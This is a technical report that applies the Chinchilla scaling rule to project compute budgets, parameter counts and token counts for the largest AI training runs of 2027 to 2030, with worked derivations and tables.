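# Projecting parameter and token counts for 2027–2030 frontier training runs with the Chinchilla rule

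## The Chinchilla rule and the terms it uses

The Chinchilla rule is a rule of thumb for dividing a large language model's computing budget between the model's size and the amount of text it learns from. As the budget grows, both should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens (word pieces) for each parameter (adjustable number). The rule is named after Chinchilla, a model that the AI company DeepMind trained in 2022 to test it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule and the experiments behind it.

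The rule can also be used for forecasting, because it gives both a parameter count and a token count from training compute alone. For the largest models of 2027 to 2030, this report considers training runs of 1e27 to 1e29 floating-point operations (1e27 is a 1 followed by 27 zeros). For that range, the rule gives about 3 to 29 trillion parameters and about 58 to 577 trillion tokens. These figures can be no more reliable than the experiments and algebra they are based on.

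### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one, though many newer models also turn images and sound into tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted 1.4 tokens per word in their web text. At that ratio, a trillion tokens is roughly 700 billion words. D is the number of tokens a model trains on, counting repeated passages each time they appear.

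Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is how many the model has. Nearly all of them are in large matrices that the model multiplies with its internal representation of the text. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Chinchilla and most other large models of its time were dense.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of a passage. The training program then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this across the whole body of text.

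The loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 13.5% every time has a loss of 2. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero on human writing, because more than one next word is often possible.

Laboratories still use this number to guide their work. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for it as a common yardstick across AI developers and published OpenAI's own record of it (perplexity is the same measure on a different scale). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from that record that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Losses are comparable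 only when measured on the same text, and OpenAI used its own code, so its values cannot be compared with the ones below.

Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOP in a training run. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. C is a total, like kilowatt-hours, and does not depend on how fast the chips are.

### Why training costs about 6ND FLOP

Training a dense model costs about six FLOP per parameter per token:

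$$C \approx 6ND$$

A training step takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number that depends on the text and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two FLOP. In the backward pass, it calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. This takes two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass, at two FLOP per parameter per token each. One gives the corrections to a layer's own parameters, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer so that its corrections can be calculated too. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, written at Google DeepMind, goes through the count matrix by matrix.

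For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 7e10 × 1.4e12, or about 5.9e23 FLOP.

The formula's main omission is part of the compute used by attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in its context. These comparisons involve no parameters, so a count based on parameters leaves them out, and the compute they need per token rises with the length of the context. How To Scale Your Model estimates that they take as much compute as everything else combined once the context length is eight times the model's width. For Chinchilla's width of 8,192, that is a context of about 65,000 tokens. At the 2,000 or so tokens that were usual in 2022, the omission is a few per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the formula against a fuller count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found the fuller count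 between 1% lower and 10% higher. This error is small for projections that span a factor of a hundred in compute, though training on very long contexts would increase it.

### The earlier answer: mostly bigger models

With C fixed, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes research on scaling laws as being, at its core, about making this choice well. A split between model size and training text is compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for its compute.

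Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave the first influential answer, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the best N grew as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. The two exponents, a and b, add up to 1 because N times D must grow in proportion to C. Ten times the compute would call for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text.

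Developers acted on this and trained most of the large models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. The figures below come from Hoffmann and colleagues' list, with the ratio calculated for each model.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
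| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

### The 2022 experiment

Hoffmann and colleagues re-examined the question with over 400 training runs, using models of 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion training tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways.

The first method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" held model sizes fixed and varied the length of training. Each size got four runs, the longest using 16 times as many tokens as the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the researchers recorded the model size and token count of the run with the lowest loss. Curves fitted to these values gave exponents of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens.

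A more direct method is to hold compute fixed. The team chose nine compute budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP and trained a range of model sizes at each, giving larger models fewer tokens so that every run at a given budget used the same compute. For each budget, final loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve. Models on the left are too small to do well even with plenty of text, and models on the right are too large to train on enough text within the budget. The lowest point marks the best model size for that budget. Fitting these points across the nine budgets gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. The team repeated this on C4, a collection of web text, and on GitHub code, and got parameter exponents of 0.50 and 0.53.

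Finally, they fitted a formula for the loss to the results of all the runs, which gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

All three results are close to an even split and far from Kaplan's 0.73. With a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, Kaplan's exponents multiply parameters by about 830 and tokens by about 12, whereas an even split multiplies both by 100.

The exponents determine how fast the parameter and token counts should grow, and the figure of 20 sets the number of tokens per parameter. Chinchilla itself was trained at this ratio, and the first method's projections stay near it, ranging from 20 to about 22 for models from 400 million parameters to a hypothetical 10 trillion.

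Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the difference between Kaplan's result and theirs, but it turned out to be a minor factor. The learning rate is the size of the step by which training shifts the parameters, and it normally shrinks during a run. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all runs, so a run measured before its end still had too high a learning rate and looked worse than it should have. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used over 900 training runs to reproduce the older law and then correct its set-up one item at a time. The exponent was about 0.85 at first, near the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had measured before adjusting for batch size (the amount of text per training step). It fell to 0.70 when they counted the FLOP of the model's last layer, and to 0.60 when they also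 shortened the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the learning rate rises. Fitting the schedule to the length of each run lowered it only to 0.57. That step was also unnecessary, because with a constant learning rate, and with batch size and optimiser settings tuned for each model size, the exponent was 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) reaches the same conclusion by a different method. Kaplan's team had left embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, out of its parameter counts. In a tiny model, these tables can hold a large share of the parameters. Pearce and Song took the Chinchilla loss formula, excluded the embeddings, restricted it to models of Kaplan's sizes, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's. Embeddings are a negligible share of large models, so this distortion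 shrinks with size, and the exponent close to 0.5 is the right one for projecting training runs near the frontier.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) had presented Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The new estimates from the small runs implied that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have had only 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind took the upper end of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This was an extrapolation, since the compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest one in the fixed-compute experiments.

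Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost all the tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly against Gopher's 60.0%, and it was ahead in 51 subjects and behind in four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, though Gopher did better on four of the 62 tasks. Chinchilla also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on these results, because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have had the test passages in its training data.

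There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison. First, the models differed in more than their proportions. Chinchilla's training used a newer optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and a more precise copy of the parameters. In a side test on a 680-million-parameter model, the optimiser and the extra precision lowered the loss on their own. Second, the compute was only approximately equal. The 6ND formula gives 5.0e23 FLOP for Gopher and 5.9e23 for Chinchilla, although the paper's own figures for Gopher range from 5.8e23 to 6.3e23 depending on the counting method. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of seven to eleven percentage points.

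The other reason, which matters more for projections, is that the test compared a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter with a ratio of about 1. The result is strong evidence that the models of 2021 were too large for the amount of text they were trained on, but rather weak evidence that 20 is better than 10 or 40. Evidence for that has to come from the smaller runs and the formula fitted to them.

### The loss formula and its optimum

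The formula gives the loss as a sum:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of compute removes it. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, the amount by which a model of size N would fall short of the perfect predictor even with unlimited training. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, because the model has seen only D tokens and taken a limited number of steps. These last two terms together are the reducible loss. A, B, α and β have to come from experiments, and α and β set how quickly the two penalties shrink as N and D grow.

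Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, recovered the data points from the published plots, found that those constants fitted them poorly, and obtained 0.348 and 0.366 instead, with E = 1.817, A = 482 and B = 2,085. The refitted constants agree better with the other two methods. Put into the formula, they show what was wrong with Gopher:

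| | E | A/N^α (size) | B/D^β (training) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher's penalty for too little training is more than twice its penalty for limited size. Chinchilla's size penalty is higher than Gopher's, but its training penalty is lower by a larger amount. Its total loss is only 0.026 lower, but that is 14% of Gopher's reducible loss.

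The best split follows from the formula by ordinary calculus. Since C = 6ND, fixing the compute and choosing N also fixes D, at C/(6N). Substituting this leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

As N rises, the second term falls and the third rises. At the lowest point the two changes cancel, so the derivative with respect to N is zero:

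$$-\alpha A N^{-\alpha-1} + \beta B \left(\frac{6}{C}\right)^{\beta} N^{\beta-1} = 0$$

Multiplying through by N, and writing D again for C/(6N), gives a condition that is easy to read:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the optimum, the parameter and token penalties are equal when each is multiplied by its exponent, so a small percentage increase in parameters would reduce the loss as much as the same percentage increase in tokens. The weighted penalties for parameters and tokens are nearly equal for Chinchilla, at 0.0283 and 0.0275. For Gopher they are 0.018 and 0.048.

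Solving for N, and then for D, gives

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{a}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{b}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}, \quad b = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where G is a constant, (αA/βB) raised to the power 1/(α+β). If α and β are equal, then a and b are both exactly one half, and parameters and tokens each grow as the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute buys ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, and the ratio between them never changes.

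The fitted values are nearly equal. The refit gives a = 0.51, and the original fit gives 0.46. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) takes both loss exponents to be one third and finds square-root growth in the Chinchilla data and in a newer collection of training runs called Farseer. However, *Skaling* (2026) finds that the best ratio in the Farseer data falls as compute rises.

Under the refitted formula, the optimum at Chinchilla's compute is about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. Halving the parameters and doubling the tokens, or the reverse, raises the predicted loss by only about 0.005. The rule therefore can't be more precise than "about 20" tokens per parameter, and a developer with another reason to depart from it can do so with little increase in loss.

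### What the rule optimises and what it leaves out

The rule gives the parameter and token counts that minimise pretraining loss for a given amount of training compute, though developers often have other goals. It assumes a dense model and enough training text that none has to be repeated.

Most obviously, developers want to use the model after training it. Running a dense model takes only the forward pass, about 2N FLOP per token, so a model half the size needs half the compute per token. Hoffmann and colleagues noted as a side benefit that Chinchilla takes less compute to run than Gopher, but their formula doesn't account for this because C counts only training compute. A company that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a model well below the compute-optimal size on more text, which researchers call over-training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta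 trained Llama 3 8B, a small model, on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, almost a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio.

Sparse models, also known as mixtures of experts, hold many alternative blocks of parameters but send each token through only a few of them. Training compute therefore depends on the number of parameters active on one token, which is the N in 6ND, while the number stored can be many times larger. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter was measured on dense models, so it does not show which of the two counts to use.

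The formula also assumes that every token is new. The runs used to fit it never completed a full pass through the training text, although Chinchilla itself was trained on some parts more than once, including about 3.4 passes through Wikipedia. When text runs short and developers have to repeat all of it many times, D no longer measures how much distinct text the model has learned from, and the best split between parameters and tokens can change greatly. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, held the supply of text fixed and found that the best model size kept growing with compute. For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla ratio gives 250 billion parameters, while their law, extrapolated to 1e29 FLOP, gives nearly 7,000 times as many, spread over a group of models whose predictions are combined.

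## Choosing the compute budget for each year from 2027 to 2030

The Chinchilla rule needs one input, the training compute C, which a forecaster has to estimate for future models. The forecaster can count the chips that a developer will have or extend the growth in compute of past training runs. Counting chips works better for 2027 and 2028. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, so the sites for those runs mostly exist already or are under construction. For 2029 and 2030, the forecaster has to rely much more on the trend.

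### Counting chips

The compute a cluster can deliver is a product of four numbers:

$$C = n \times s \times u \times t$$

Here n is the number of chips and s is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. The utilisation, u, is the fraction of that peak that training achieves, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four to look up, but you can estimate it from a past run. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 4e25 FLOP, using 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 can perform about 1e15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used. At full speed, 16,000 of them would have performed about 1e26 FLOP in 72 days (6.2 million seconds), so utilisation was about 40%.

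The same calculation gives a budget for 2027. The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Its actual chips may be faster, but counting them in H100-equivalents means that a single speed will do. Suppose the company gives the whole site to one run for 100 days, about the length that people in the industry have guessed for GPT-4:

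$$1.5\times10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 5.2\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same cluster could deliver about 1.0e28 FLOP in those 100 days. A run of that size is therefore possible at an existing site, but only if its owner stops using the chips for anything else.

The compute budget is a product of several inputs, so errors in them compound. With the same number of chips, Colossus 2 delivers 2.8e27 FLOP in a 72-day run at 30% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, but ten times as much, 2.8e28 FLOP, in a nine-month run at 40% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic.

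The obvious basis for the 2028 budget is Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January of that year. A 100-day run there would use about 1.3e28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 2.6e28 in 8-bit.

Longer runs are a cheap way to get more compute from the same chips, and developers have used it. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. There is a limit, though, because a long run commits the developer to the chips and methods of the day it began. A simple model shows where the limit lies. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date, and progress makes a later start more productive at a continuous rate g per year. The value of a run lasting L years is then proportional to

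$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is greatest when L = 1/g. The institute's estimates are that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. The best length is then about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches its own median estimate, which has a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, training times would reach the limit around May 2027, though the interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth would have to come from more chips or faster ones.

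### Extending the trend

The second method starts from the largest known training run. As of September 2026, that was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 and trained with about 5e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings. In the same summary, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6.

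If training compute grows 5 times a year from mid-2025, it reaches about 1.3e28 FLOP in mid-2027 and 1.6e30 in mid-2030. The 2030 figure is 5e29 at 4 times a year and 3.9e30 at 6 times, a more than sevenfold difference after five years of compounding.

Most of this growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, training costs have been rising about 3.5-fold a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar about 1.49-fold. Together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. If spending on the largest run stopped rising, better chips would increase its compute by only about half each year.

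Growth in the largest sites gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. Multiplying this by the 1.4 from longer runs gives 4.6 a year for training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer that trains at one site is limited to 3.3 a year unless it links several sites.

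### What could be built by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run physically possible by the end of the decade would use about 2e29 FLOP. That is 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4 (2e25 FLOP), roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

It projected that electricity would be the first constraint on training runs. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1's, which needed 27 megawatts. By 2030, however, chips might be 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and the run would spread its energy use over 3 times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or 6 gigawatts.

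On the supply side, the institute's central guess was that US data centre capacity could grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with uses other than AI taking 60 of them. That leaves 30 for AI. A company with a third of this, putting 80% of its share into one run, would have about 8 gigawatts, spread over several sites. The margin over the 6 gigawatts needed is thin, and each step of the estimate is uncertain, so the ranges deserve as much attention as the headline figure:

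| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| AI chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Delays in communication between chips | (not a matter of supply) | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The central estimate for chips was 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The limit in the last row arises because training steps happen one after another and each takes some minimum time, however many chips share the work. Epoch AI also estimated how much compute the available training data would support, with a range starting at 6e28 FLOP.

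These are limits on what the power grid and the chip factories could support. The institute noted that such a run would also depend on companies being willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but it largely left aside whether they would.

A forecaster can estimate each year's budget by starting from 2e29 FLOP in 2030 and dividing by 4 for each earlier year, which matches the 2024 forecast's growth rate of 4 times a year. This gives about 5e28 FLOP in 2029, 1.3e28 in 2028 and 3e27 in 2027. The same method gives 8e26 for 2026 and 2e26 for 2025, and the figures for those two years can be checked.

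### Whether the trend has held

The 2025 figure was too low, since Grok 4 used two and a half times as much compute as the path allows for that year. In *AI in 2030* (September 2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI expected growth of 4 to 5 times a year to continue and the largest models of 2030 to use about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest at the time. That means 5e29 FLOP if the starting point is Grok 4. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a keynote transcript, gives a similar figure of three more orders of magnitude "in the next few years", but includes no calculation to support it.

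*AI in 2030* also gives a reason to doubt the faster end of its range. A frontier run was using about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips, and that capacity was growing 2.3 times a year. If compute per run grows 4 times a year and runs don't get longer, a single run would take up about 40% of all capacity after five years. At 5 times a year, it would need more than 100%. So growth of 5 times a year can't last until 2030 unless chip production speeds up, runs become much longer, or developers get more FLOP from each chip.

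There is little public evidence on training compute after mid-2025. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have led to a run of about 2.5e27 FLOP by mid-2026, and *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of the limits to scaling, uses 4e27 FLOP as its example for a model trained in 2026. But Epoch AI's September summary lists nothing above 5e26 FLOP. That may be partly because the summary is out of date, since it gives the size of the largest data centre as 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than half that of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed growth of 5 times a year on 5 November 2026, but that rate is an average since 2020, so a year without a new record would hardly change it.

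The inputs to training have kept growing. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5x a year. Developers can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, and they had room to do so. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The trend held until mid-2025, and developers have had enough hardware to continue it since then, but no published run shows that any of them has.

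A forecaster should also state whether the budget is for the largest run or the best model, because for a time the largest run did not produce the best model. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 1e27 FLOP for pretraining under the old pattern, in which each generation used about a hundred times as much compute as the last. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its compute. Developers had found that extra compute improved models more in the later stages of training, which still used little of it. The essay predicted a return to the old growth rate once those stages had become large, "though perhaps not for long."

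### A lower path and a faster one

A more cautious forecaster can assume that funding limits training compute before electricity does, and that pretraining clusters level off at about 2 gigawatts. The models of 2028 to 2030 might then get roughly 2e28 FLOP of pretraining compute, about 900 times GPT-4's. That amount is plausible given the hardware, since Hyperion could deliver between 1.3e28 and 2.6e28 FLOP in 100 days. Growth beyond that level would be slow unless AI companies were earning something like a trillion dollars a year.

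"Lower" describes this path at the end of the decade. In 2028 it is slightly above the 1.3e28 FLOP obtained by working backward from the 2024 forecast. It then stays flat while the forecast path grows sixteenfold, so by 2030 it is a tenth of the forecast.

The fastest published path is from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, April 2025), which supplied the compute figures for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. In this scenario, the leading company finishes training runs of 1e27 FLOP in May 2025, 4e27 in February 2026 and 2e28 in March 2027. It then trains the March 2027 model further, adding 1e28 FLOP by August 2027 and another 1e28 by December.

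The 2e28 figure comes from the same calculation as the Colossus 2 example. Dean projected 38 million H100-equivalents worldwide, with the leading company using 14% of them and devoting 36% of its share to training. That gives 1.9 million chips for training, which at 1e15 FLOP per second each and 30% utilisation deliver about 1.8e28 FLOP in a year. Colossus 2 has close to that many chips now, so the result is three and a half times larger than the 5.2e27 in that example mainly because the run lasts a year instead of 100 days.

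Run length also explains part of the 2024 forecast. Epoch AI had to assume a run of more than 300 days for a single 5-gigawatt campus to reach 2e29 FLOP, which is longer than its later estimate of the best length. Money explains much of the remaining difference. The cluster for a run on the scale of *AI in 2030* would cost about $200 billion, so the lower path suits readers who doubt that a company will spend this much on one cluster. The AI 2027 path depends on AI revenue and AI-driven research both growing very quickly. So far its dates look too early, since its first listed run was supposed to reach 1e27 FLOP by May 2025, and the largest run known two months later had half that.

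The paths also differ in scope because the lower one covers only pretraining compute, while the other two cover all the compute used to train the model.

### Taking off what is not pretraining

The Chinchilla formula describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining on D tokens, and it has no term for later training. Much of that later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. A large part of the compute goes into generating the attempts. Including that compute in C = 6ND would treat it as pretraining compute and make both N and D too large.

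The correction was negligible until about September 2024, because developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, changed this. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the compute used for their reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and after that it could grow only as fast as the total budget.

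Dean put pretraining at 60% of training compute in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 40% in 2026, labelling this part of the forecast a best guess. The shares for 2027 are only 5% to 10% because the company in the scenario starts no large pretraining run that year and keeps improving the model it already has. At the 2026 share, that model got about 8e27 FLOP of pretraining out of its first 2e28. By December 2027 its total training compute has reached 4e28 FLOP, but the pretraining is still 8e27. The Chinchilla rule should therefore be applied to all the pretraining compute that went into a model, regardless of the pretraining share in its release year.

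A company's total compute is an even worse substitute. Dean's leading company has 4e28 FLOP available in 2026. It uses 40% of this for training runs and 40% of that share for pretraining, so pretraining gets 6.4e27 FLOP, or 16% of the total. The rest goes to uses such as serving customers, running experiments and generating synthetic training data.

An error in the share of compute that goes to pretraining causes a proportionally smaller error in the parameter and token counts, because both grow as the square root of compute. If half the budget goes to pretraining, both counts are 29% lower than if all of it does, and if only a tenth does, they are 68% lower.

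### Counting FLOP at lower precision

An H100 does about 1e15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 2e15 on 8-bit ones, so switching to 8-bit training doubles the FLOP a cluster performs in the same time. C = 6ND doesn't account for precision, so C should be the number of operations the chips actually perform. This assumes that an 8-bit operation is as useful for learning as a 16-bit one, which is the favourable case.

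Forecasters risk applying the doubling for 8-bit training twice or not at all. Dean's forecast is in 16-bit FLOP, so its 2e28 run becomes 4e28 if the company trains in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's 2e29 already assumes 8-bit training by 2030, so it needs no adjustment. For an estimate from chips, the forecaster has to choose a precision when choosing the speed, as in the two results for Colossus 2.

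### Budgets by year

The table gives pretraining compute only, in FLOP, for the largest run of each year.

| Year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7e26 | 1.6e27 | 8e27 |
| 2028 | 2e27 | 6e27 | 3e28 |
| 2029 | 7e27 | 2.5e28 | 1.3e29 |
| 2030 | 2e28 | 1e29 | 5e29 |

The middle column is half of the 2024 forecast, which is 2e29 FLOP for 2030, divided by 4 for each earlier year. Halving it assumes that pretraining is 50% of training compute, which is Dean's figure for 2025 and little better than a guess for 2030.

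In the low column, pretraining reaches 2e28 FLOP only in 2030, the last year of the lower path's range. The least favourable estimate of US power supply would allow the same amount that year. Each earlier year's budget is a third of the next year's, because growth of 4 times a year falls to roughly 3 times once training runs stop getting longer.

The high column starts from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, multiplies it by 4 each year, and assumes that reinforcement learning returns to being a small share of the total. By 2030 it reaches the thousandfold increase given in *AI in 2030*. Its 2027 figure equals the pretraining compute of Dean's March 2027 run, before any doubling for 8-bit arithmetic.

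Actual budgets for 2027 and 2028 are more likely to be above the middle column than below it. Colossus 2 could complete the middle run of 2027 in about a month, even in 16-bit arithmetic, and the high run in 77 days in 8-bit. Hyperion would need about four months for the high run of 2028. From 2029 on, the budgets can't be checked this way because most of the sites needed are not yet built, and the high column depends on someone being willing to pay for them. The budget reaches 1e28 FLOP between 2028 and 2029 in the middle column, and shortly after 2027 in the high column.

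## Calculating parameters and tokens from the compute budget

Two equations turn a pretraining budget into a parameter count and a token count. A dense model's training costs C = 6ND, and the Chinchilla rule sets D = 20N. Substituting the second into the first leaves N as the only unknown:

$$C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{120}}, \qquad D = 20N$$

For a run of 1e28 FLOP, the calculation is:

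$$\frac{10^{28}}{120} = 8.33\times10^{25}, \qquad N = \sqrt{8.33\times10^{25}} \approx 9.13\times10^{12}, \qquad D = 20N \approx 1.83\times10^{14}$$

The model would have about 9.1 trillion parameters and train on about 183 trillion tokens. Both counts are 130 times Chinchilla's, and the training compute is about 17,000 times Chinchilla's.

The same calculation gives the unadjusted figures below, which assume a dense model, the Chinchilla ratio and as much fresh text as the rule requires.

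| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Parameters (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 2.9 | 58 |
| 3e27 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 1e28 | 9.1 | 183 |
| 1e29 | 29 | 577 |
| 2e29 | 41 | 816 |

Multiplying compute by 10 multiplies the parameter and token counts each by √10, or about 3.2. If budgets quadruple every year, both counts double every year. In the middle budget projection, the largest model therefore grows from 3.7 trillion parameters trained on 73 trillion tokens in 2027 to 29 trillion parameters trained on 577 trillion tokens in 2030.

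The high compute budget for 2030 is 25 times the low one, but the corresponding parameter count is only 5 times as large, at 65 trillion compared with 13 trillion.

The 2022 paper includes a projection at almost the same scale as the worked example. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that compute-optimal training of a 10-trillion-parameter model would take 1.30e28 FLOP and 216.2 trillion tokens. The rule gives 1.2e28 FLOP and 200 trillion tokens, about 8% less of each, because it uses a rounded 20 tokens per parameter and the projection uses 21.6. This agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not independent evidence for the result, since the rule and the projection come from the same experiments. The projection also uses only the first of the paper's three methods, and the third favours smaller models at large budgets.

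### Storage and training steps

A trillion parameters take up one terabyte at one byte each (8-bit numbers) and two terabytes at two bytes each (16-bit). The weights of the 1e28 model would therefore take up 9.1 terabytes in 8-bit or 18 terabytes in 16-bit, and those of the 1e29 model would take up 29 or 58 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 114 H100s just to hold the 8-bit weights of the 1e28 model. Chinchilla's 16-bit weights fit on two H100s.

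Training takes several times more memory than this. Chinchilla's optimiser stored an extra four-byte copy of every parameter, which would add 37 terabytes for the 1e28 model. It also stored running averages for each parameter.

At 1.4 tokens per word, 183 trillion tokens would be about 130 trillion words, or 1.3 billion books of 100,000 words each.

The training program processes these tokens in large batches and updates the parameters once per batch. Epoch AI uses a batch of 60 million tokens in its calculations, a speculative figure for the largest batch in GPT-4's training. Chinchilla's largest batch was 3 million tokens. At 60 million tokens per batch, training the 1e29 model on 577 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 million updates. To finish in nine months (270 days), the cluster would have to complete one update every 2.4 seconds.

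Training steps have to happen in order, because each one starts from the parameters the last one produced. Adding chips can shorten a step, but it can't make two steps run at once. Each step of the 1e29 FLOP run takes about 1e22 FLOP, since it trains a 29-trillion-parameter model on 60 million tokens.

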